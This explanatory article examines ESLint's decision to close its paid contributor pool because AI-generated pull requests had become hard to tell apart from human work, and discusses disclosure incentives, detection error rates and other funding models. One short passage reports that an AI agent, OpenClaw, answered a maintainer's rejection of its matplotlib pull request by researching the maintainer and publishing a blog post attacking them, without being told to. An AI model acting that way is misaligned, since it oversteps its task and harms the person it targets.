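# ESLint's paid contributor program and the strain of AI-generated code on open source

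## ESLint, pull requests and the people who review them

On 13 November 2026 ESLint, the project behind a popular tool for checking JavaScript code, stopped paying outside contributors. Since 2022 it had set aside money for them each month in a fund called the contributor pool. Nicholas Zakas, who created ESLint, announced the closure in ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026), writing that AI-generated pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) were "now dominating the project". Gooding's *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (2026) reports that the programming language Rust, the game engine Godot and the data-transfer tool curl have also tightened their rules for contributions. Godot banned autonomous AI agents, according to Hackaday's *Godot’s New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop* (2026); "slop" is maintainers' name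 for low-quality AI output that nobody has properly checked.

### What ESLint does

ESLint is a linter, a program that examines code without running it and points out probable mistakes. Because it is open source, anyone may read its code, use it and propose changes to it. Programmers run ESLint inside their text editors, where it underlines faults as they type, and many teams also run it automatically whenever someone adds code to a shared project.

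ESLint's *no-cond-assign*, the documentation for one of its rules, has a good example of such a fault. A programmer wants to check whether a user is a manager and types:

`if (user.jobTitle = "manager")`

JavaScript uses two or three equals signs to compare values and a single one to store a value. So this line makes any user a manager instead of checking whether they are one, and the program continues as though the check had succeeded, without showing an error message. With the rule switched on, ESLint reports the line. Programmers sometimes store a value there on purpose, so by default the rule allows it if they put an extra pair of parentheses around the assignment.

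Fixing exceptions like that one is a good part of the project's routine work. Releasebot's *Eslint Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the project's own notes, shows a new version every two weeks through the autumn of 2026, and most versions fix rules that had behaved incorrectly in rare cases. Each fix tends to be small and self-contained, so an outsider can take it on.

A great deal of software depends on the result. ESLint's *Find and fix problems in your JavaScript code*, the project's home page, put downloads at 196 million a week in early December 2026 and names Microsoft, Airbnb and Netflix among the users. At the end of 2025 the figure was about 71 million. (Automated systems account for many of these downloads, so the number of people is far smaller.)

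### Who runs it

Very few people maintain ESLint. Its *Governance* rules give a Technical Steering Committee (TSC) of at most five members the final say over technical direction and which outside contributions the project accepts. The TSC meets every other week in a chat channel. Reviewers and committers rank below the TSC, and all three groups are maintainers, with the authority to accept changes and the responsibility for keeping the software working. Committers promise at least two hours a week, including one for sorting issues and reading pull requests. Committers may bill the project $50 an hour and reviewers $80, though ESLint still describes itself as the work of volunteers in their spare time.

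Nobody applies for these posts. To become a committer, an outside contributor must first have sent at least ten technically significant pull requests, each documented and tested well enough to accept with little effort; a reviewer needs fifty pull requests. For a committer, an existing committer then makes the nomination and the TSC votes. ESLint therefore also finds its next maintainers through pull requests from strangers.

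ESLint is legally part of the OpenJS Foundation, a nonprofit for JavaScript software. According to ESLint's account of how its team is organized, the foundation owns the project's copyrights and trademarks and can provide legal advice, but plays no part in daily work. The foundation also doesn't receive or control donations to the project, according to *ESLint*, the project's public fundraising page on Open Collective.

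Those donations come mostly from companies. In its review of 2025, ESLint (2026) reported income of $204,452, with Automattic and Airbnb the largest sponsors at $24,000 each. It spent $262,150 and covered the difference from its reserves. Most of its spending, $170,966, went to maintenance and development. If all of that were paid at the hourly rates above, it would pay for between 2,100 and 3,400 hours, or one to two people working full time for a year.

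Many people have contributed to ESLint, but few do so regularly. Ecosyste.ms, a service that gathers data on open source projects, counts 1,162 accounts with at least one change in ESLint's main code, 84 of which were active in the most recent year it covers. A few of the accounts are automated. Zakas and Milos Djermanovic together made about a fifth of all the changes.

### How a bug fix gets in

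Before the current wave of AI tools, a user reported on ESLint's public tracker that a rule about line breaks was missing some cases it should have caught. The user filled in the project's form with the settings, a code sample, and the expected and actual results, then traced the cause. The rule's code assumed that every arrow function (a compact way of writing a function in JavaScript) opens with a parenthesis, but newer versions of the language allow some that don't. The user also offered to send a fix, and did all of this on their own time.

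A public report like this is an issue, and a maintainer now has to find out whether it is right. An older guide for the team, ESLint's *Managing Issues*, sets out the procedure: a team member who can verify the bug labels the issue "accepted" and asks whether the reporter would like to submit the fix. The label is a promise of sorts. It tells outsiders that the team will take a pull request on the subject, and ESLint's *Work on Issues* asks them not to send one for an issue that lacks it. Where a report is vague, somebody on the team must write back for the missing detail, and in ESLint's *Report Bugs* the maintainers remind users that this takes time away from fixing things. (Small fixes can skip the issue altogether if the pull request explains itself, though reviewers still look for one when a change touches ESLint's core.)

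Writing the fix falls to the sender. Outsiders can read ESLint's code but cannot alter the official copy, so the contributor works on a personal copy. ESLint's *Submit a Pull Request* lists what has to be in place before sending:

- the correction itself, with no unrelated changes mixed in
- tests for it, even if that part of the program had none before
- documentation for anything users will notice
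- a clean run of the project's whole test suite
- a one-line summary of at most 72 characters, in a fixed format

The correction may take only two or three lines, but a newcomer usually spends most of the time learning enough about ESLint to know which lines to change.

When a pull request arrives, a bot checks the format of the summary and whether the sender has signed the agreement that lets the project use their work. Automated tests also run on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. GitHub's *chore* (2026), the record of one routine update from May, shows 69 separate checks. If something fails, the sender has to find out why, and reviewers don't need to look until the bot's checks pass. This step takes the team almost no work, but tests can only catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to test for.

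A person then reads the change. Under ESLint's *Review Pull Requests*, reviewers check whether the title matches the problem, the code follows the project's conventions, the tests actually verify the change, and the change needs documentation. The larger question is whether the fix is correct, and answering it requires understanding the code around it. A bug fix needs approval from one committer. A new feature needs approval from a reviewer or TSC member plus one more team member, and a change that could break users' existing setups needs approval from two TSC members. Software also helps a little with review. When team member lumirlumir (2026, *docs*) proposed adding a section on AI use to an issue form, GitHub's Copilot left a review comment, but Djermanovic merged the change.

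Most reviews lead to questions or requests for changes. The sender revises the code and adds the new version to the same pull request, and whoever asked for the revision is expected to confirm that it addresses their point. This can happen several times. If the sender doesn't respond for 17 days, a maintainer may close the pull request with a comment explaining why, and the time spent reviewing it is lost.

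If all goes well, a maintainer merges the pull request, accepting it into the project's code. Bug fixes normally wait two days first, or three if they arrived on a weekend, so that other team members can object. The guide includes a reminder for the person merging to thank the sender. The sender has no further obligation after that, but the maintainers have a little more code to look after.

### What coding agents can do

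A contributor can now have a machine do almost all the work of preparing and submitting a pull request. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that write text and code on request. A coding agent is an LLM with tools to search a project's files, edit them, run programs and read the results. If a contributor gives an agent the address of an accepted issue and tells it to fix the bug, it can find the faulty rule, reproduce the problem, change the code and write a test. It can then run the test suite, fix any failures, write the description and open the pull request. In *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, Danjou says a person needs thirty seconds to paste an issue into an AI tool and submit the result.

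*Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes, from a maintainer's side, how someone can submit fixes without having to choose the bugs or use the software. The person asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to list interesting open source projects, then to find problems in them, and then to send pull requests with the fixes.

Some agents keep acting after they submit a pull request. Danjou describes an agent called OpenClaw that submitted a change meant to speed up matplotlib, a charting library. A maintainer closed the pull request because the project reserves certain issues for human contributors. Without being told to, the agent then looked into the maintainer's coding history and published a blog post attacking them.

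AI tools can also produce good code, and in late 2026 they can do skilled optimization work inside a mature program. On the day it closed the contributor pool, ESLint released version 10.15.0, whose main improvement was "made primarily with AI assistance", according to the release notes. The change sped up the step in which ESLint works out which settings apply to which file. In the team's benchmark of 1,500 files, this step became more than three times as fast with Linux and macOS file paths and about 15% faster with Windows paths. Part of the gain came from analyzing each pattern in the settings once instead of once per file.

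ESLint's maintainers also expect coding agents to be regular contributors. In September 2026 they added AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that agents read before starting work, and included the requirement to disclose AI use. ESLint's *AI Usage Policy* still requires people who submit AI-generated code to review and test it personally. They must also answer the maintainers' questions themselves rather than pass them to the AI, because the maintainers want to talk to a person.

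### Code, issues and security reports

The column *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) treats code changes, problem reports and vulnerability reports as separate ways to contribute. The separation matters because a project can restrict one without restricting the others.

A pull request changes code if it is merged, so someone has to approve it. An issue changes no code by itself, but a maintainer still has to spend time reading it and trying to reproduce the problem. ESLint's AI policy reflects this difference. People must disclose AI use in both, but only AI-generated pull requests need an accepted issue first, and the team closes any that lack one without reviewing them.

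ESLint asks people to report security vulnerabilities through a GitHub advisory, which maintainers can discuss in private, instead of the ordinary issue tracker. A public report would tell attackers about the flaw before a fix exists. Maintainers can hardly leave a doubtful security report for a month, as they could a feature request, because it may describe a real vulnerability. Some projects have also run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security flaws; curl had one until 2026.

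In practice, issues, pull requests and security reports have started to overlap. Neil's project now gets pull requests where it used to get issues. The issues it still gets often include an AI-generated analysis. Security reports are more numerous than ever, and they often include an AI-generated fix.

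## How the contributor pool paid outsiders

ESLint paid nobody until 2019. Its maintainers worked during lunch breaks, at night and on weekends, and in February of that year ESLint (2019) wrote that security problems and long-term planning had become hard to handle this way. The team opened a donation account on Open Collective, where anyone can see donations and spending, and aimed to raise $20,000 a month. By November sponsors were giving just under $10,000 a month, according to a progress report by ESLint (2019).

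### Paying the team first

The team waited until the last quarter of 2019 to start paying people so it could see where donations would settle. TSC members could then bill $50 an hour for almost anything they did for the project, including meetings and answering users' questions, up to $1,000 (20 hours) a month each. ESLint's *A year of paying contributors* says the project set the cap to save part of its donations and to keep people with full-time jobs from burning out on a second one. Members' participation rose slowly once the payments began, and the team called the arrangement a success.

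Hiring one person for longer hours went badly. Kai Cataldo, a longtime maintainer who had recently left a full-time job, agreed to work 20 hours a week for $5,000 a month, about half of what sponsors were giving ESLint at the time. He still needed other work to make a living, and looking for it took up much of the rest of his week. ESLint cut the post to 10 hours a week and $2,500 a month, but this didn't solve the problem, because fixed commitments make it harder for a freelancer to find other clients. Cataldo gave up the post but stayed on the TSC.

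The team also tried some smaller payments. It gave $250 each to several people who had done an unusual amount of work on version 7, though not everyone could take part because some countries have strict rules on self-employment income. Kevin Partington, another longtime contributor, earned $25 an hour for helping users in the project's chat. In 2020 ESLint began sending $100 a month to each of several smaller projects whose code it relies on, hoping that donations to large projects would also reach smaller ones.

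In February 2022 the team turned these experiments into a spending plan, described in ESLint's *Paying contributors, sponsoring projects, and more*. Nobody on the team wanted to work on ESLint full time, so they decided to spread the money as widely as possible. Every team member could bill by the hour, at the $80 and $50 rates that still apply today. Five of the projects ESLint depends on received $150 a month each, as did some related community projects. The contributor pool paid people outside the team.

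The team thought it unfair to pay its own members for a pull request and give an outsider nothing for a similar one. It paid outsiders for finished contributions rather than at the hourly rate. First-time contributors rarely keep timesheets, and the team had no way to check the hours of people it didn't know, so hourly pay would be "too easy to exploit". This way nobody could gain by padding their hours, but the committee had to judge from the result how much each contribution deserved.

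### From merged pull request to payment

ESLint paid outsiders from its general income, most of which came from sponsors on Open Collective and GitHub. Smaller amounts came from website advertising and from Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers of widely used software. At first ESLint set aside $1,000 a month for outsiders.

Outsiders could earn a payment for code, documentation, answering questions in the chat or anything else that helped the project. The contribution only had to be "non-trivial", which the 2022 plan does not define. Nobody had to apply. At the end of each month, the TSC reviewed outsiders' contributions and awarded at least $100 to each person who qualified. They then received an email with instructions for collecting it.

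A transcript from 6 April 2023 (ESLint, 2023) shows how informal the review could be. Zakas and Djermanovic, then the only two members of the TSC, got to the pool near the end of their meeting. They searched GitHub for pull requests labeled "contributor pool" and merged in March. They set aside one of the first results because an earlier month's awards had already covered it, and agreed on $100 for each of the other two. Djermanovic then noticed that the search used the wrong year. A second search returned far too many results, and a third gave the right list. One of the two contributors had declined payment before, so Zakas had only one person to contact. If nothing else came in, ESLint spent $100 of its $1,000 that month.

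A search for merged pull requests can't find someone who spent several evenings helping users in chat, so a team member would have had to remember that person and bring them up. Nobody did in April 2023, and the December 2024 awards were also all for pull requests.

By then there was more to pay for. In the notes of its committee meeting on 9 January, ESLint (2025) listed four people and a total of $650 for December:

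- $250 for three pull requests to ESLint's plugin for JSON, a common data format
- $200 for one pull request to the main project
- $100 each for two others

The notes don't include a reason why one pull request earned twice as much as another. Even the larger awards were modest next to the team's own pay, since $100 covers two hours at a committer's rate. In its review of 2022, ESLint (2023) described the pool as a way to thank people for contributions that made a difference, and these amounts fit that description better than they fit a wage.

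ESLint later replaced the fixed $1,000 with 10% of its monthly income, but it hasn't said when. An early copy of its *Donate* page lists the $1,000 and regular donations of $12,128 a month. A later copy lists the 10% rule, along with 5% for the projects ESLint depends on and another 5% for community projects. Regular donations had fallen to $9,647 a month by then, and 10% of that is $965, slightly less than the old sum. The change only made the pool bigger if ESLint also counted other income, such as one-time gifts.

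ESLint's *Sponsors* page lists two such gifts from January 2026 totaling almost $20,000, about twice what regular donors give in a month. If they counted as income, they would have added nearly $2,000 to that month's pool.

### What ESLint paid out

The payments below come from the announcement in which ESLint closed the pool, and the income figures from its yearly reviews.

| Year | Paid to outsiders | Change on previous year | ESLint's total income | Payments as share of income |
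|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7,900 | – | $211,656 | 3.7% |
| 2023 | $4,500 | −43% | $180,647 | 2.5% |
| 2024 | $14,100 | +213% | $187,964 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | $24,680 | +75% | $204,452 | 12.1% |
| Total | $51,180 | | $784,719 | 6.5% |

Payments slightly more than tripled from 2022 to 2025, growing an average of 46% a year, while ESLint's income fell by 3%. The growth was far from steady. In 2023 the pool paid out less than half of the $12,000 that the original rule would have set aside. It also paid less than outsiders had received in 2021, before the public announcement, when ESLint gave them more than $6,000. Including those 2021 payments, which the official total leaves out, outsiders received over $57,000 from 2021 through 2025.

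ESLint has not published a figure for 2026, although the pool ran until 13 November. Its Open Collective accounts are public, but most expenses there have no tag, and no tag separates pool payments from other spending. ESLint usually publishes its yearly review in January or February, so the figure may appear in early 2027.

The pool was never one of ESLint's largest costs. The project spent nearly $60,000 on redesigning its website, more than it paid through the pool in four years. ESLint (2024) also reported giving $24,400 to other open source projects in 2023, more than five times what outside contributors received that year. By 2025, outside contributors received more than other projects did, $24,680 compared with $16,500.

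The payments for 2024 and 2025 look high compared with the sums ESLint said it would set aside. The $14,100 for 2024 is more than twelve months at $1,000, but it is well within 10% of that year's income ($18,796), so it fits the new rule if that already applied. The 2025 payments were higher than either rule would allow. They averaged $2,057 a month, while 10% of ESLint's average monthly income of $17,038 was about $1,704. Over the year, they exceeded 10% of income by $4,235.

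In its review of 2024, ESLint (2025) attributed the pool's higher cost to a large number of outside contributions. A year later, it wrote that it had "significantly increased" its investment in the pool. The project had reserves to draw on, and it spent almost $60,000 more than it earned in each of the two years reviewed. ESLint did not explain in either review why the payments went above 10%.

Unspent money from earlier years could account for it. If the $1,000 rule applied throughout 2022 and 2023, the pool ended those two years with $11,600 left over, far more than the excess in 2025. But ESLint has never said whether leftover money carried over. The $100 minimum could also explain the excess. ESLint had promised to pay everyone who made a non-trivial contribution, and in an average month of 2025 the pool could cover only 17 payments of $100. If more people than that qualified, the committee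 would have had to either break the promise or exceed the limit.

The timing of the awards explains little. The committee awarded December's money in January, so the $650 for December 2024 probably went into the 2025 accounts, but the awards for December 2025 would likewise have gone into the 2026 accounts.

### Whether the money drew people in

ESLint hoped that paying outsiders would bring in more contributions, and Zakas wrote in ESLint's closing announcement that in many cases it had. He also wrote that most first-time contributors hadn't known about the pool, so most of any effect must have come after somebody had fixed a bug for their own reasons and then received an unexpected email about a payment. Zakas credits the pool with bringing people back and, eventually, with new team members, many of whom are still with the project.

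That is plausible, but he gives no numbers for either, and a person who sends one good fix may well send another without being paid. Because each new fix could earn another award, the pool's records would show many repeat contributors even if the money had never influenced anyone's decision to contribute. At least one person who had already declined a payment contributed again in April 2023 without taking the money.

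Returning contributors may also have hoped for a better-paid role. Under ESLint's governance rules, ten substantial pull requests can lead to a committer's post at $50 an hour, which soon adds up to more than an occasional $100 payment. Four people joined the team in 2025, but ESLint hasn't said how many had first received money from the pool or whether the payments influenced them.

The growth in payments is also weak evidence. Payments fell 43% in 2023 with no announced change to the rules, so something other than the offer of money must affect how much outsiders do. In 2024 ESLint released a major version and official plugins for two more languages, which gave outsiders more to work on. Weekly downloads rose 65% during 2025, and more users tend to find more bugs. The totals also depend on both the number of awards and their size, and ESLint hasn't published yearly figures for either.

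A fairer test would compare how often outsiders came back after their first merged pull request, before and after the payments began, with the same figures for a similar project that paid nobody. Much of the data is public, since GitHub keeps old pull requests and their labels, but ESLint has not published such a comparison. The 2025 figures would need particular care because the pool may have paid for some AI-generated code. ESLint's AI policy rules out payment for work "created primarily by AI", but some contributors didn't disclose using AI.

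## Why ESLint stopped trying to tell human work from AI work

ESLint created the contributor pool to pay people for their time, but its maintainers could only see the finished work. For the first few years, the work was a good enough measure of the time, because anyone who sent a correct fix for an obscure rule had almost certainly spent an evening or two learning how the rule worked. Once a contributor could get the same fix from a coding agent in minutes, the maintainers had to find out how the contributor had produced each pull request before they could decide whether to pay for it.

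### From the first AI submissions to the closure

ESLint's closing announcement, written by Zakas, is the fullest account of what went wrong, though it gives the order of events with few dates. In 2025 the team began to see more AI-generated issues and pull requests, debated whether to pay for them from the pool, and decided not to. Zakas wrote that the team was happy to have these contributions. But someone who points an AI tool at ESLint and types "fix this" hasn't spent much time learning how the project works, and the team wanted to use the pool to attract people who had.

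ESLint said little publicly that winter to suggest trouble. In its review of 2025, published in January 2026, it described the growth in payments as an investment in "high-impact work" by outsiders. The review has a passage on AI, but it covers ESLint's own products: a connector that lets AI models run ESLint and read the results, and a trial in which GitHub's Copilot shows ESLint's warnings during code review.

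The first dated requests for disclosure come from the following month. On 18 February Djermanovic merged a change by lumirlumir that added a checkbox about AI use to the forms for bug reports, change requests and documentation problems in one of ESLint's smaller repositories. The change also added a note asking people not to open a pull request until the team had accepted the issue. lumirlumir had copied the approach from ESLint's main project, where the new forms arrived with version 10.0.1, according to the release notes reproduced in *Update dependency eslint to v10*. A full AI usage policy, also written by Zakas, followed in March, when ESLint (2026) released version 10.1.0.

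Because only some contributors disclosed their use of AI, the maintainers began to investigate pull requests themselves, which Zakas calls "due diligence". He says this grew harder as the models improved, but he doesn't say what the maintainers looked at or how long it took.

The team added an AGENTS.md file in September so that AI agents could find the disclosure requirement even if the people running them had never opened the policy. Two weeks later it deleted a separate file for Claude and kept only AGENTS.md. The team also kept revising the forms for human contributors. Release notes collected by Releasebot list new wording for the AI options in the pull request form on 30 October and another revision of the templates on 13 November. The 13 November release also removed the contributor pool from ESLint's documentation, as the team ended the payments that depended on contributors' answers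 about AI.

The closure took effect immediately. Zakas wrote that everyone was tired of spending time working out whether a pull request was AI-generated. He didn't say in the announcement what would happen to contributions that ESLint had merged earlier in November and would normally have considered for payment at the end of the month.

Zakas also wrote that the growing expense was not the reason. Although the pool's payments in 2025 equaled about 43% of that year's deficit, the team had raised the payments despite a similar deficit the year before. If money had been the problem, the team could have kept the pool and gone back to a fixed monthly limit. The time spent on investigations is a more convincing reason. An hour of a reviewer's work costs ESLint $80, so an hour spent checking who wrote a small fix would cost nearly as much as the $100 award for it.

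### What ESLint asks of people who use AI

ESLint still accepts AI contributions. Its guide for new contributors says they are welcome if people follow the rules on disclosure and human review. Closing the pool did not change which code the project merges.

ESLint's AI usage policy requires people to disclose their use of AI, test AI-generated code, and answer questions themselves. The team may close an issue or pull request with undisclosed AI use without reviewing it, and may block people who repeatedly fail to disclose. Contributors must also edit generated text to make it concise and easy to read, and the team may close a submission solely because they didn't.

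ESLint requires an accepted issue for AI-generated pull requests, so maintainers control how many tasks are eligible. Without this rule, someone could ask an agent to search all of ESLint for possible improvements and send dozens of changes that nobody requested.

ESLint says it doesn't pay for work "created primarily by AI" because it wants to encourage human creativity and effort. The policy doesn't define "primarily", and the word is hard to apply to a bug fix. Suppose a contributor spends an evening tracing a fault through ESLint's code, finds the cause, and asks an AI model to write a three-line fix. The AI wrote all of the code, but the contributor did the kind of learning that Zakas wanted to reward. Another contributor might ask an agent to find and fix the fault, then rewrite the three lines by hand. A human wrote that code in the narrow sense, but the agent did the hard part of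 the work. To apply the rule fairly, maintainers would need to know how each contributor arrived at the code, and a pull request is a poor record of that.

The project that set the policy works closely with AI companies. In July 2026, ESLint (2026) announced that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, had become a sponsor at $1,000 a month.

### Why disclosure cost contributors money

Once the team had ruled out paying for AI work, contributors had a financial reason not to disclose it when asked. Anyone who admitted that an AI had created most of a pull request would receive nothing, but could get the normal award by hiding it unless a maintainer noticed.

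A little arithmetic shows how large the penalty would have to be to make hiding unprofitable. Let *A* be the award, *p* the chance that maintainers detect the AI's work, and *L* the value of whatever the contributor loses if they do. Disclosing brings in nothing. Concealing brings in, on average:

(1 − *p*) × *A* − *p* × *L*

A contributor therefore gains by concealing AI use whenever *L* is smaller than *A* × (1 − *p*) / *p*. If the award is $100 and maintainers catch 90% of generated work, a penalty worth about $11 cancels the gain. If they catch only 60%, it must be worth about $67.

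A contributor who hopes to become a committer and bill $50 an hour would be foolish to risk their reputation for $100. But someone who sends one pull request from a new account and never intends to return has almost nothing to lose, because the policy reserves blocking for repeated violations. The rule therefore put the least pressure on the people the maintainers knew least about.

But money can't explain all of the concealment. Most first-time contributors hadn't heard of the pool, so they could hardly have been hiding AI use to get paid from it. Some may simply have skipped the question. Others had a reason unrelated to payment, because a disclosed AI pull request without an accepted issue is rejected immediately, while a similar one that passes for human work may get a review. People who contribute to improve their CVs, as Neil suspects some do, may also prefer to let employers think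 they wrote the code themselves. Closing the pool removed only the financial reason for hiding AI use.

The instructions in AGENTS.md may reveal AI use by some contributors who would otherwise not mention it. Developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, discussed a similar file in *doc* (2025). One participant worried that it could lead to accidental disclosure, since an agent might add a line to its work naming the AI tool. Another, maflcko, replied that this was one of the cases the file should cover, because people who want to hide their AI use but don't read their own submission have only themselves to blame. This approach works best on careless contributors, since anyone who reads the submission can delete the line in seconds, and maintainers then have to go back to judging the code.

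### How often maintainers would get it wrong

A hypothetical example, with no figures from ESLint, shows how better models affect the pool. Suppose outsiders send 100 pull requests, each from a different person and each good enough to merge. AI created 60 of them and people wrote 40, but nobody discloses whether they used AI. The maintainers wrongly flag 10% of the human work as AI-generated and pay $100 for each pull request they don't flag.

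| Generated work the maintainers catch | Human pull requests paid | Generated pull requests paid | Generated share of payments | People wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 6 | 14% | 4 |
| 60% | 36 | 24 | 40% | 4 |
| 0% (no checking) | 40 | 60 | 60% | 0 |

When the maintainers catch 90% of generated work, 6 of the 42 payments go to AI work, or $600 out of $4,200. A project might accept that as the price of running the program. When they catch 60%, 24 of the 60 payments go to AI work, or $2,400 out of $6,000. In both cases, they refuse to pay 4 people who did the work themselves. Better models can therefore make the results much worse by making generated work harder to catch, even if the maintainers review just as carefully.

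The maintainers could become more suspicious, which would catch more generated work but also lead them to wrongly refuse more people. Each of those people would have spent an evening on ESLint for nothing, and the project would in effect have called them a liar. Because the pool was supposed to bring contributors back, wrongly refusing someone is probably a worse mistake than accepting generated work.

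The share of AI work also affects how often accusations are false. If AI had created only 20 of the 100 pull requests, maintainers with the weaker detection rate would correctly flag 12 of them and wrongly flag 8 of the 80 human ones, so two in five of their accusations would be false. If AI had created 60, only one in ten would be false. AI contributions were presumably less common in early 2025 than in late 2026, so an equally careful accusation would have been more likely to be false in early 2025.

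Zakas wrote in the announcement that AI-generated pull requests were dominating the project, although the team could no longer reliably identify them. Both can be true, because estimating a total is easier than judging each case. In the example, maintainers who catch 60% of generated work and wrongly flag 10% of human work would flag 40 pull requests. If they knew those two rates, they could calculate that 60 were generated, but they still wouldn't know which ones. The announcement gives no figure for the share at ESLint, so "dominating" is the impression of the people who read the submissions.

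Research gives little reason to think that automatic detectors would have solved the problem. In *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code*, presented at a software engineering conference in 2025, Hyunjae Suh and colleagues found that existing tools performed poorly and didn't work well enough on new kinds of code to be practical. The best detector they built reached an F1 score of 82.55%, which combines the share of AI code it caught with the share of flagged code that was AI-generated. If the two shares were equal, the detector would miss about 17% of the AI code, and about 17% of the code it flagged would be human-written. The study also used models that were old by the standards of late 2026.

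A typical ESLint fix is harder than most code to attribute to a person or an AI. The correction may be only two or three lines long, which leaves little text to judge. The project also uses Prettier, a program that rewrites code into one standard layout, so spacing and line breaks can't be used to identify the author. Contributors have to follow the project's conventions and write tests in the same form as existing tests, and a good human contributor and a good coding agent will often do this in much the same way.

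That leaves the text around the code. A long, padded description or an oddly formal reply can suggest that an AI wrote it, but plenty of people write that way too, especially if English isn't their first language. ESLint's policy further weakens this sign by telling contributors to trim generated text and improve its formatting. Doing so saves maintainers reading time, but it also removes some of the best evidence of AI use.

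Gerrit, a project that makes a code review tool, has run into the same limit. Its July 2026 minutes record that it is technically difficult to identify code from AI agents or stop agents from submitting it under a contributor's name (Gerrit, 2026). Its developers planned a policy that makes the human contributor fully responsible for the code, including any part an AI wrote. They also pointed to the legal agreement that contributors must sign before submitting code.

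Gerrit's answer works for deciding what to merge. If the code is correct and a person will answer for it, the project can accept it without knowing who or what wrote it. ESLint does much the same. But the pool's payments depended on the authorship itself, so making a person responsible for the code didn't tell the committee whether that person should get $100. (The developers of the programming language Zig say a ban on AI contributions needn't be perfectly enforceable to be useful, but a payment rule has to produce a yes or no for every contributor.)

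### The "AI monitors"

Investigating contributors was already unpleasant when only the maintainers did it, and then other people started doing it for them. Zakas calls these people "AI monitors" and says they seem to go out of their way to expose others for using AI without disclosing it.

Some people commented on pull requests, insisting that an AI had written them and that the pool shouldn't pay for them. Some went through the pool's monthly reports looking for recipients who might have used AI. Others sent Zakas direct messages, warning that certain accounts were really AI and urging him to look closely before paying them. He wrote that all of this "took the joy out of" the pool.

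ESLint's openness made the monitoring easy. The project reported its awards every month, and anyone could search GitHub for the "contributor pool" label that the committee used. This openness let sponsors see where their money went and let contributors compare their awards with other people's. But the reports also gave anyone with a suspicion a list of paid contributors to start from.

The monitors may well have been right in many cases. If AI work made up most of the submissions and some contributors were hiding it, even a random accusation had a fair chance of being correct. The maintainers still had to check each one, or they risked paying someone who had broken the rules or refusing to pay an honest contributor because of a stranger's guess. Each message therefore added to the work the team was already tired of. When the message was private, the accused person might never learn of it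 or have a chance to reply.

A contributor who did get to reply would have had trouble proving the work was their own. Early drafts and a detailed explanation of the fix would help, but an AI can produce both. A live conversation would be better evidence, but an hour of the maintainer's and contributor's time could easily be worth more than a typical award.

Zakas doesn't speculate about the monitors' motives or say how many there were. Some may have cared about the rules or sponsors' money, and others may have objected to AI in open source altogether. A handful of persistent people could have caused everything he describes.

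### Other ways to spend the money

ESLint could have changed what it paid for instead of closing the pool, but whether that would have been better depends on what the pool was for. In 2020, ESLint wrote that it ultimately wanted to pay most, if not all, contributors, because all contributions are helpful. By the time it announced the pool in 2022, the team also thought it was fair to give people something for giving up part of their day, even if they contributed only once. When Zakas announced the pool's closing, he also mentioned the people who came back and the connections between them as benefits.

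The simplest change would have been to pay for any useful result, whether a person or an AI produced it. Nobody would need to investigate how the work was done, contributors could disclose AI use without losing money, and the monitors would have nothing to report. This policy would also fit the idea that all contributions are helpful.

But this plan would pay people for very little time. If a submission takes thirty seconds, as Danjou estimates, a $100 payment would attract a great many people, and ESLint couldn't keep its $100 minimum. The pool's budget of about $1,700 a month, divided among the 100 pull requests in the example, would pay about $17 each. That might still interest someone running an agent at scale, but it would mean little to a person who had worked all evening.

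ESLint could have limited the damage by paying only for issues it chose in advance, at a set price for each, so that the maintainers controlled the total cost. But the money would usually have gone to whoever submitted a fix first, and a newcomer learning the code by hand would almost always have lost to an AI agent. ESLint would have gotten its bugs fixed, which already happens without payment, and would have spent its money on the people who need the least encouragement.

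Paying only known contributors would solve a different part of the problem. typescript-eslint, a related project that lets ESLint check TypeScript code, has used this approach, and ESLint gave it $1,800 in 2025. According to an older proposal for its rules, *Project Governance*, the project divides money from its sponsors each month among contributors who have reached certain tiers. Contributors earn points for writing issues and pull requests, reviewing other people's, and helping in the project's chat.

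To move up a tier, contributors have to show that they can work with the team over time. Under typescript-eslint's *Contributor Tiers*, maintainers look for consistently good issues and pull requests, an understanding of users' needs beyond the contributor's own preferences, and few repeated basic mistakes, such as asking for a review while tests are failing. Contributors who have been active for a few months can ask about advancing. They have more to lose if they are caught hiding AI use, so the penalty in the earlier calculation grows even if detection doesn't improve.

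Requiring months of unpaid work before paying contributors would disadvantage newcomers, whom the pool was meant to include. Someone who fixed one bug and left would get nothing. Contributors could also use AI throughout those months, although it would be harder to hide in long technical discussions. ESLint already has a version of this system in its path from outsider to committer, which remains the way to get paid now that the pool is gone.

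Some people want projects to reward review instead of code. Chiang argues that AI has made code so quick to produce that reviewers are now the bottleneck. Chiang therefore wants outsiders to help review changes, write tests that reproduce problems and describe problems clearly, and wants projects to count this work as contributing. Chiang doesn't propose paying for it, but if ESLint spent money on review, the money would at least go toward work its maintainers need help with.

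The PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language PHP, is one example of paid review. Its contractors reviewed or commented on 1,685 pull requests from the community in 2025, according to the foundation's impact report, cited in *Who reviews the patch AI helped write?* (Robertson, 2026). The figure doesn't separate full reviews from short comments, so it gives little indication of how much time they spent. Robertson chose the foundation for funding while working at the web company GoDaddy. Before budgeting money for review, Robertson would first ask maintainers where pull requests wait longest and what paid reviewers could help them reach sooner.

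PHP's reviewers are specific people whom the foundation has hired as contractors. Offering strangers the same pay for reviews would bring back ESLint's original problem, because an AI can write a review as easily as it writes code, and CodeRabbit already sells AI reviews. A maintainer would have to read each paid review to judge its quality, then decide whether a person had written it. Newcomers would also struggle to review ESLint's code, since they usually learn how it works by changing it.

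If ESLint wants more help with review, hiring a few trusted people would probably be the best use of the money. That program would serve a different purpose, though. It could make the project easier to run, but it would do little for the person who fixes one bug in an evening and is pleasantly surprised to get an email about $100. Of the plans above, only paying for every useful result would still reach that person, and ESLint would have to give up the idea that it was paying for their time.

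### The same question for the team

Closing the pool didn't end ESLint's payments for code. ESLint says it uses its funds to pay team members and contractors, among other things. The payment rule in its AI policy applied to team members as well as the pool, and its wording doesn't mention contractors. The description of the 13 November change mentions only removing a reference to the pool. If the rest of the rule's wording stayed the same, it now covers only team members.

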